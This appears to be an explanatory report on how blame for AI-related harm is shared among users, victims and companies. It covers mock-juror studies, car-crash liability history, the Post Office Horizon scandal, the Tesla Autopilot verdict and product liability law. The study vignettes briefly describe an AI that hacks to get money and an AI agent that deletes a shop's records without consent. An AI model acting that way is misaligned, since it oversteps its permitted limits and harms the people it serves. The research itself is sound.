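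The researchers then told about 160 new participants that the developer had either skipped its safety tests or ignored the results. When the user had asked only for money and the developer had skipped its tests, readers thought the developer had caused the harm about as much as the AI that did the hacking. When the user had ordered the hacking and the developer had ignored its test results, they rated the developer's part in causing the harm well above the AI's, at about 78 against 54, and close to the user's. Scores for the user fell, especially when the user had asked only for money, but scores for the AI barely changed. In this story, being able to blame the AI did not stop readers from blaming the developer, but the vignette told them plainly what the developer had done wrong, which a company would not volunteer.

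Another experiment described the same system in more technical detail, as a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame of the user dropped from 50 to 28. The added detail seems to have reduced blame of the user, but the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the groups.

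The design of a product can also push blame towards the user. In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found across several experiments that people assign more responsibility to a human who could in theory have taken control, even when that person had no time or ability to act, as in some self-driving car crashes. Adding a manual mode that nobody can use in time seems an easy way to create what Elish called a "moral crumple zone". However, blaming the driver more does not necessarily mean blaming the manufacturer less, since people can blame both.

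### What mock jurors did with the machine's fault

A court can't order an AI system to pay, so jurors who want to blame one have to decide whether to assign its share of the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this decision with 199 American adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether someone acted carelessly, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable.

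Each participant then judged two of four cases in which someone lost $100,000. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with kidney disease damaged his kidneys by fasting on a friend's advice while following an AI-written diet. In the other two, a chatbot leaked a novelist's manuscript and an AI agent deleted a shop's records. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that had developed and deployed it, then divided it again after learning that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault.

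At the first attempt, 36% of participants assigned the AI some of the blame in at least one case. This was much more common in the manuscript and deletion cases, where the company had contributed to the harm, than in the other two, where it had not. Participants who saw more mind in the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the story. This seems to conflict with Joo's findings, although Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story itself.

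Participants assigned the AI some fault in 97 judgments. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues measured what happened to that fault against two baselines. They explain the baselines using three participants who began with identical figures in the manuscript case.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| P167, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
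| P099, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| P033, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Under the absolute baseline, the company should absorb the AI's whole share, much as an employer answers for an employee's fault. P167 did this. Under the proportional baseline, the remaining parties keep their relative shares, so multiplying each figure by 100/85 brings the total back to 100. The company's 40 becomes 47, as in P099's answer. American courts commonly use the same method when one of several defendants can't pay. P033 departed from both baselines by giving the company less fault than it had at the start, even though the AI's 15 points had to be reassigned among the remaining parties.

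Such choices affect how much a victim can recover, because many states reduce damages by the victim's own share of fault. The novelist could claim up to $90,000 of the $100,000 loss under P167's figures, but only $75,000 under P033's.

By the absolute baseline, fault "leaked" to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 judgments, or 73%. By the proportional baseline, it leaked in 26 of 95, or 27%. (This excludes two judgments in which participants had given the AI all the fault, leaving no other shares to scale up.) So in most of the 71 judgments, victims and users took on no more fault than a proportional split would have given them. The absolute baseline makes sense if you already believe that a company should answer for everything its system does, but the 27% figure is better evidence that removing the machine changed people's view of who was at fault.

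Even the smaller figure may overstate the effect of removing the machine. The study had no control group that divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. The researchers also wrote all four cases so that the victim had contributed to the loss, for instance by ignoring advice to back up the data. This gave participants a reason to shift fault to the victim that they would lack in many real cases. Everyone who judged a case read the same description of it, so the experiment didn't test whether a more technical account of the harm would have helped the company.

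The participants then divided the fault a third time, after learning how the law would turn their percentages into money. Some learned rules with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies all compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Few changed their percentages enough to cross such a threshold. One participant who crossed it cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, while giving almost the same reasons as before. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose that careless companies and careless users should each be liable for the full damages owed to the victim. This would help a victim when the fault has moved to a user who can't pay, but not when it has moved to the victim.

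### Can it be useful to blame a machine?

Most of these researchers treat blaming the machine as a mistake that may do harm. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system can't itself be responsible, but they reply that such blame can also contain evidence about what went wrong, which critics lose when they dismiss all of it as scapegoating. They sort this evidence into three kinds of complaint.

Complaints of ignorance, such as "I don't know how it works", suggest that the company failed to explain its system. Complaints of diminished control, where the system overruled someone or left them unable to step in, suggest that the company gave it too much authority. In cases of condemnation, people object that the system did something nobody should allow, and a technical repair alone will not answer that objection.

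One participant in the mock-juror study, P145, gave 65% of the fault to the AI agent that deleted the shop's records "without checking with anyone first". In complaining about diminished control, P145 correctly identified a missing safeguard. The researchers had told participants that the company could easily have built a feature that asked for consent before deleting files. Yet P145 declined to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The complaint would have led to the company only if someone had asked who left the safeguard out.

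Killoran and Park want institutions to ask that question. Their article is an opinion piece, and they leave it to future research to link the types of complaint to legal outcomes. A company could also adopt only part of their approach, treating complaints as useful feedback for its engineers while still denying that it did anything wrong.

### From vignettes to verdicts

Researchers can use vignettes to study how much fault people assign to an AI system, and who receives that fault when the system can't be blamed. Verdicts don't show this, because an AI system never appears on a verdict form. Researchers can also change one fact at a time, which no court can do. Vignettes are therefore reasonably good evidence that a particular detail can change a judgment, but they are poor evidence of how large the change would be in a trial.

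The main difference is that researchers decide the facts in an experiment. Carro and Lagnado could state that the developer had skipped its tests. In the UnitedHealth case, the parties still dispute whether nH Predict led to any denials, and the patients needed a court order to obtain internal documents. Jurors also hear lawyers argue about who should be held responsible for what a machine does, and then deliberate together.

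Nguyen, Xu and colleagues cite two studies of real juries. Hans (2000) found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals, but were also suspicious of people who sued over injuries. The higher standard should make it harder for a company to avoid blame by pointing to its software, while the suspicion is consistent with some mock jurors shifting the machine's fault to the victim. Best and Donohue (2012) found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so would bar all compensation. Real jurors may therefore adjust their findings to reach a result they consider fair, though other differences between the states could also explain the pattern.

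Most disputes never reach a jury, and vignettes may be a better guide to what happens earlier. Customers and job applicants usually judge a company on their own and from a few facts, much as participants in an experiment do. If applicants think a rejection was fair because an algorithm made it, they may never ask for the records that would show it was unfair.

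## When has an engineering explanation moved blame from users to manufacturers?

For much of the twentieth century, Americans blamed car crashes on drivers. A common joke held that the most dangerous part of a car was "the nut behind the wheel". Safety campaigns taught people to drive better, police punished those who drove badly, and engineers improved the roads. In *Four Paradigms* (2015), the historian Peter Norton describes these decades as a time when experts hoped to prevent crashes by controlling traffic. Careless driving does cause many crashes, but few people asked how the car's design affected its occupants during a crash, so manufacturers faced little blame unless something broke.

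### The second collision

The engineering explanation that moved blame for car-crash injuries from drivers to manufacturers began with Hugh DeHaven, who survived a mid-air collision while training as a pilot in 1917. He came to suspect that the buckle of his safety belt had caused his worst injuries. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet, arguing that their survival depended largely on how the surface they hit had spread the force of the impact. The same reasoning applies to a passenger who hits a dashboard.

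DeHaven's group at Cornell University went on to collect police and medical reports on thousands of car crashes, with money from the armed forces and later from Ford and Chrysler. The researchers recorded what had injured each person as well as who had caused the crash. They found, for instance, that people thrown out of a car were much more likely to die, and manufacturers fitted stronger door latches in the mid-1950s. This research separated the cause of a crash from the cause of an injury, so a death could be attributed to a rigid steering column even if a drunk driver had caused the crash.

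Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, brought this work to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused manufacturers of putting style and cost ahead of safety. General Motors made him more famous by hiring private detectives to investigate him, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. That September, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, under which the federal government sets safety standards for new cars. A 1972 federal study did not support Nader's best-known technical charge, which concerned the Chevrolet Corvair's handling. It found that the Corvair was no more prone to loss of control than comparable cars.

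Courts were slow to accept that a manufacturer might have a duty to protect people in crashes it had not caused. Roy Evans died when another car hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, which had an X-shaped frame without side rails. His widow argued that GM should have foreseen such crashes and that rails would have protected him. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), two of the three judges on the Seventh Circuit panel upheld the dismissal of her claim. They held that a car's intended purpose did not include collisions, even if its manufacturer could foresee them. They noted that GM also knew people might drive into water, but nobody thought it had to fit its cars with pontoons. They said it was up to legislators to require cars that were safer in a crash, if the public wanted them.

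Judge Roger Kiley dissented, citing more than 45,000 road deaths a year. He also noted that the 1959 Oldsmobile, another GM car, was advertised as having steel side rails that gave "added protection against impacts on the body sides".

Two years later, in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair when a head-on crash drove the steering shaft into his head. The shaft ran unbroken from just ahead of the front tyres to directly in front of the driver. Larsen claimed that it had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. GM again argued that its cars were not intended for collisions. The court called this "much too narrow and unrealistic", because collisions were "statistically inevitable". The court held that manufacturers did not have to build an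 accident-proof car, but did have to take reasonable care to limit injuries in the "second collision", when the passenger hits the inside of the car.

Under *Larsen*, the manufacturer pays only for the additional injury its design causes. If a crash would have cost a driver $20,000 anyway, and a badly designed steering column raised the loss to $100,000, the manufacturer would owe $80,000. GM objected that juries would find this hard to calculate, and the judges replied that difficulty was no reason to leave an injured person with nothing. A careless driver would remain responsible for the crash. The judges assumed a defect to decide whether Larsen could sue, so the ruling did not establish that the Corvair was defective.

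The engineering argument was nearly the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why Evans's widow lost and Larsen won. Different judges decided the cases under different states' laws, and Congress passed the 1966 Act between the two decisions. GM argued that safety standards should now come from the government, but the Act expressly preserved ordinary injury claims and listed protecting people in crashes among its aims. The Larsen judges could also quote a GM safety engineer, who had written in 1962 that collisions between two cars were so common that "car structure has to be evaluated under these conditions".

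The Seventh Circuit continued to follow *Evans* for some years. In *Schemel v. General Motors Corporation* (1967), it held that GM had no duty to guard against misuse of a car's power by a "wantonly negligent driver". It did not overrule *Evans* until 1977.

How much the new account of crashes improved safety is less clear. In 1921, about 24 people died for every 100 million miles Americans drove, compared with 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2019. The death rate therefore fell by roughly 3% a year both before and after the Act, and better roads and emergency medicine contributed in both periods. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the federal standards had not reduced deaths at all, because people in safer cars drove less carefully.

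In a much more favourable federal estimate from 2015, Charles Kahane calculated that vehicle safety technologies saved about 600,000 American lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But seat belts work only if people wear them, and the states eventually passed laws to punish those who don't, so part of the benefit came from regulating users again.

The effect on responsibility is clearer than the effect on deaths. After *Larsen*, injured people could sue over a design that had not caused their crash, and most American courts came to accept such claims. But *Larsen* came 26 years after DeHaven published his study. Crash research showed what people could ask manufacturers to change, but it took legislation and court rulings to oblige manufacturers to make those changes.

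### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

In the British Post Office scandal, the users alleged a technical fault and the organisation denied it. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters owned most branches and ran them under contract. When Horizon showed a cash shortfall at a branch, the Post Office required the sub-postmaster to cover it and often brought charges of theft or false accounting. British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

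A bug discovered at Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015 shows how the Horizon software could create a debt. A member of staff was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when the screen did not respond as expected. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. On paper the branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

English law made such errors hard to expose. Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it served little purpose. This was partly because most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant could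 in theory supply that evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records.

The presumption mattered most to people with little money or technical help. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who represented himself, to repay about £26,000, and he faced legal costs of £321,000. In 2010 a court sent Seema Misra, who was pregnant, to prison for theft. Shortly before her trial, Fujitsu staff had written up a bug that had put the accounts of about 60 branches out of balance, but nobody told her lawyers.

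About 550 sub-postmasters, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), their technical expert, Jason Coyne, examined thousands of Fujitsu's internal records, including a log of known errors that the Post Office had at first resisted handing over. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that his team could change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Post Office's expert relied largely on statistics to argue that bugs could account for only a tiny part of the losses.

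The judge, Peter Fraser, preferred Coyne's evidence. His December 2019 judgment examined the alleged bugs one at a time in a long technical appendix, and concluded that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The error records could show that Horizon could produce a false shortfall and had done so in some branches, while an average could not establish whether a particular sub-postmaster owed money.

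The technical findings cleared many people, but slowly. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. The retired judge Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early system could make errors. He also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He left most questions of responsibility for a later volume.

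Compensation also came late. The sub-postmasters settled the *Bates* case for about £58 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it, leaving them roughly £20,000 each. By the summer of 2025, later schemes had paid out more than £1 billion, mostly from taxpayers because the state owns the Post Office. Fujitsu, which supplied the software, was not a defendant in *Bates*, and in January 2024 it accepted only that it had a moral obligation to contribute. The engineering evidence was therefore much more effective at shifting blame from the software's users to the Post Office than at making Fujitsu pay.

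The 2024 Act did not change the presumption about computers. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform it. Simply restoring the old rule could require prosecutors to prove that a phone or camera worked before they used a text message or photograph from it. The ministry was therefore interested in treating software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts, differently from ordinary digital records.

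### Autopilot and the distracted driver

The sub-postmasters were mostly innocent, and DeHaven's distinction let courts disregard a driver's fault. Driver-assistance software creates a harder problem because its design may affect how carefully people drive.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must still watch the road. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. He dropped his phone, reached for it, ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

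McGee's own statements gave the manufacturer strong grounds to blame him. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later agreed that it was his job, not the car's, to notice stop signs, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car takes about 11 seconds to cover that distance.

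Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla over the car's design. The car's sensors had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot's steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee switch it on on a two-lane country road. During the three months he owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, including once on the day of the crash. He often restored it by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive.

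These facts made McGee's carelessness evidence against Tesla. The company had recorded his habits, so it could hardly call them unforeseeable. After a fatal crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had also recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers more effectively. According to the court order, Tesla did not respond.

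The plaintiffs proposed three changes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes in order to attack. Tesla could have used geofencing, software that blocks a feature outside approved areas; used a camera to check whether the driver was watching the road; or made the car brake automatically for hazards outside its lane.

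McGee believed that his car had malfunctioned, but Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial, Fortune (2025) reported. She let the jury consider whether Autopilot's design was defective, which did not require a fault in McGee's particular car. Calling the crash a malfunction would therefore have helped the plaintiffs less than showing that the system had worked much as Tesla designed it.

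Tesla replied in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that no car can be foolproof and that no vehicle sold in 2019 could have prevented this crash. The judges in *Evans* had similarly written that a manufacturer need not make a car "accident-proof or fool-proof". The Chamber of Commerce adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for nothing and cause a rear-end crash.

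This is a strong answer to the proposal for wider automatic braking, but a weaker answer to geofencing. Tesla had already told drivers where to use Autopilot, and geofencing would only have enforced those instructions. It is less certain whether any of the changes would have saved Benavides. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot, and that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped him from accelerating. One of them, Mary Cummings, thought he reached for the phone because he trusted the car to compensate, but McGee himself had not testified to that.

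In August 2025 the jury assigned McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was a little over $42 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which the division of fault did not reduce, so Tesla owed about $243 million in total.

The result depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing, even if a jury accepted every criticism of the design. An earlier commentary, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, reports that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla.

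Drivers' families may still get settlements. In September 2026 the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that Tesla had settled a claim over a driver who died in California in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire engine. The terms are confidential, so the settlement does not show how much responsibility, if any, Tesla accepted.

The Florida verdict could still be overturned or reduced. Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending that summer. Tesla had argued in its motion to Bloom that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $127 million. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, argues in *WLF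 Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the driver was primarily responsible. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026, but Electrek notes that its sponsor can reintroduce it.

### Who could get at the evidence

In all three disputes, people blamed the user first, and the evidence against the company came partly from its own records or staff. Kiley found GM's advertisement in the widow's brief, and the Larsen judges quoted GM's engineers. The sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's error log. The Tesla plaintiffs had to recover a record of what the car's cameras had detected, which Tesla had told them it did not have.

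*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Trisha Thadani and Siddiqui, describes how the plaintiffs got the data. The car had sent the record to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and marked its own copy for deletion. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the Autopilot computer from the Florida Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who found the data within minutes. Tesla then discovered that it had held the data all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy". Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the record on purpose, but she ordered it to pay the cost of the recovery.

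Both sides used the record at trial. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, both less than two seconds before impact at 62 miles per hour. The plaintiffs argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he could have reacted if he had been watching the road. Tesla later complained that the dispute over the missing data had prejudiced the jury. That is plausible, so the verdict is uncertain evidence that the design argument alone persuaded jurors. Some of the $200 million may reflect their view of Tesla's conduct after the crash.

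Technical evidence can also put blame back on the user. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. That finding rules out the simplest accusation, that the software alone caused the crash, but it does not settle whether the design was reasonable.

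A user who cannot produce technical evidence may lose before anyone examines the product. Insurance Journal (2026) reported another case, in which a woman blamed a crash on her Tesla's touchscreen. A federal judge in New York dismissed her claim because she had offered no expert testimony, so the ruling does not show that the touchscreen worked. Expert help is expensive, and the data may be getting harder to obtain. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that he could not extract the same record from a car that crashed today.

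## How does product liability law turn an engineering choice into legal fault?

The Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a death even though nothing in George McGee's car had broken. It could do so because of rules American courts developed over much of the twentieth century for when a manufacturer must pay people injured by its products. At the start of that century, a manufacturer was usually liable only to the customer it had sold to directly.

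### From careless makers to defective products

Donald MacPherson was injured when a wooden wheel collapsed on the Buick he was driving. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company, so Buick argued that it owed him no duty. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court disagreed. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a manufacturer had to take care if its product would clearly endanger people when badly made, and if it knew that people other than the first buyer would use it. Buick could not shift the blame to its supplier, because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weak wood. The ruling was an early answer to the problem of many hands, since it obliged the company that assembled the product to check the parts.

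MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, which is hard for someone who has never seen the factory. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favor, ruling that jurors could infer carelessness from the explosion.

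Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the court was imposing liability without fault while pretending otherwise. He wanted to make manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products however careful they had been. He argued that the manufacturer was in the best position to reduce the danger and could insure against the cost and spread it across its prices, whereas an injury might ruin the person who suffered it. He also argued that an injured person rarely knows enough about how a company makes its products to prove what went wrong.

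Traynor's view became California law in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). William Greenman was using a home workshop tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed weak set screws, which let parts of the machine come loose as it vibrated. Traynor, now writing for the whole court, held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will not inspect it for defects, and a defect injures someone. Most other states adopted some version of the rule over the next two decades.

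An excellent testing programme gave a bottler a good defence against a charge of carelessness. Under strict liability, it no longer excused the bottler when a bottle exploded, because courts now focused on the condition of the product and much less on the conduct of the people who made it.

### Why design claims drifted back towards negligence

The new rule depended on what counted as a defect, and courts came to recognise three kinds. A manufacturing defect makes one unit differ from the maker's design, as with Escola's bottle, whereas a design defect is present in every unit. In a failure to warn, the maker leaves out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable danger.

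Manufacturing defects are the easiest to judge because the court can compare the product with the maker's own design. In a design case, the injured person objects to the design itself, so the court needs another standard. The stakes are also higher, because a finding against one unit implies that every other unit built to the same design is defective.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. The test works well for a chair that collapses, but badly for a machine with an exposed blade, whose danger is obvious, and for technology that few people understand. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where jurors can judge from everyday experience how safe a design should be. Few people have a settled expectation of how often a diagnostic model should miss a tumour,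 so this limit would probably exclude many claims about AI.

The main alternative is the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Many courts require the injured person to show a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. This comes close to the ordinary test of negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

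B < P × L

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential summaries of the law, adopted a similar approach to design in 1998. Its test covers foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Some courts have kept a little more of Traynor's rule by assuming that the manufacturer knew about every danger known by the time of trial. But in many states, a jury in a design case now makes much the same calculation that a careful engineer would have made before the product went on sale.

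### An invented example

Suppose a developer sells an AI system that recommends medicine doses to patients at home. The developer could add a safeguard that sends unusual doses to a pharmacist to check. Each year, the pharmacists would cost $3 million, and the delays would reduce the system's value to patients by $4 million. The safeguard would prevent three injuries a year, each causing $4 million in harm. These figures are invented.

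| Invented case ($ million a year) | Running cost | Lost usefulness | Harm prevented | Is leaving it out a defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 3 | 4 | 12 | Yes (7 is less than 12) |
| Greater loss of usefulness | 3 | 10 | 12 | No (13 is more than 12) |
| Only one injury prevented | 3 | 4 | 4 | No (7 is more than 4) |
| Lighter safeguard, two injuries prevented | 1 | 2 | 8 | Yes (3 is less than 8) |

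On the first estimate, leaving out the safeguard is a defect, but it stops being one if the lost usefulness exceeds $9 million. At $10 million, for example, the injured patients bear $12 million of harm a year themselves. A lot of money can therefore depend on how patients' annoyance at waiting was measured. A patient who loses that argument could propose a lighter safeguard, perhaps one that checks only the most dangerous drugs. The patient would also have to show that the safeguard would have caught the dose that did the harm.

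Real juries rarely see the calculation laid out this clearly, and any monetary value placed on an injury is debatable. The other figures come mostly from the company, which knows how many patients have complained and how many near misses it has recorded. It may also have tested the safeguard on some users to see how many gave up. An outsider can count lawsuits and press reports, but these usually leave out most injuries.

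The California Supreme Court took account of this imbalance in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). It held that once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Most states have left the burden of proof on the injured person.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 summary, damage to a company's earnings is not a reason to excuse a design, so a company cannot, at least in principle, count its own lost sales as lost usefulness. In practice the two can be hard to separate, since people pay less for a product they find less useful.

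Traynor's arguments about insurance support a different result in the second row. If the developer had to pay for every injury its system caused, it would still leave out the safeguard, because the safeguard would cost $13 million and the injuries $12 million. But it would compensate the patients and could add that cost to its price. Under the risk-utility test, the engineering estimate determines both whether the safeguard was worthwhile and who bears the loss.

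### Technical arguments that help the defendant

A company's most direct defence, which Tesla used in Florida, is that nobody could have built anything better. Where the law requires a reasonable alternative design, the injured person generally needs an expert to propose one, and the company's engineers can then explain what problems it would have caused. They may be right. For example, a safeguard that blocks dangerous advice about medicines may also block advice that somebody urgently needs.

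A related defence concerns the state of the art, meaning what was technically possible when the company sold the product. Samuel Bailey died in 1973 after his fishing boat hit a stump, threw him into the water and circled back into him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court held that jurors could consider evidence that such switches were not yet on the market when the boat was sold. The court distinguished what was feasible from what was customary. Hand had made a similar distinction in 1932, in a case about tugboats without radios, when he wrote that a whole industry might be slow to adopt available devices.

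Courts have disagreed about whether a company should be liable for dangers nobody could have known about. In 1982, New Jersey's highest court ruled that asbestos manufacturers could not defend themselves against failure-to-warn claims by arguing that the danger was unknowable. Two years later, in a drug case, the same court limited that ruling to the circumstances of the asbestos case. Most American courts now excuse a company for not warning of a danger it could not have discovered.

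With AI, a company may have a further advantage if nobody can explain what the system did. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that a system's autonomy can shield developers and users by obscuring what they foresaw and intended. They propose that courts instead treat observable features, such as the system's safety architecture, as evidence of how much care its makers took. This should help a patient who claims that the developer should have had a pharmacist check large doses, because that claim doesn't require knowing why the model recommended one. It should help less with a claim that the developer trained the model badly, which may require that explanation.

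A developer can also deny that its software is a product. The 1998 summary, as Mukherjee and Chang note, defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Software that runs on a company's own servers looks more like a service, and people injured by a service generally have to prove negligence. The law also treats information separately. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. The judges suggested in passing that software might be different if it fails to do what it was designed to do. Some judges have since allowed design claims against chatbot makers to proceed.

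Licence terms are the least technical of these defences, and their strength depends on the kind of loss. American courts seldom allow a standard disclaimer to defeat a consumer's strict-liability claim for physical injury, and an injured bystander has not agreed to any terms. But in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), Traynor himself held that strict liability did not cover commercial losses, which buyers and sellers could allocate by contract. A company can therefore rely on its terms far more safely when its software loses a customer's money than when it injures somebody.

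AI may not need its own liability statute. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general judge-made rules can already handle new technology, while special legislation quickly becomes outdated and tends to favour the large companies that help write it. The history of product liability partly supports this view, since neither Cardozo nor Traynor needed a new statute. But 47 years passed between *MacPherson* and *Greenman*, and people injured in the meantime had to prove negligence. European lawmakers have chosen to legislate rather than wait for courts to adapt the rules.

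### The revised European directive

The European Union (EU) has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, establishes that software is a product, whether people install it on a device or use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information, such as the text of an e-book, is still not a product. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for defects in that product.

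The test for a defect resembles the consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm", so a developer will find it hard to excuse harm by calling the system autonomous.

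The rules of evidence may matter more than the definitions. The patient in the invented example would still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the patient presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court could order the developer to disclose what it knew. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents.

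If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, which is similar to what happened to Gladys Escola. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

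A further presumption deals with opacity. Even after the developer discloses everything, the patient may still face "excessive difficulties", perhaps because proving the cause would mean explaining how the model works. The patient then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, which is easier than meeting the high degree of probability that some national courts demand. The patient does not have to explain the model to show that explaining it would be too hard. The company can contest each of these presumptions, so liability is not automatic.

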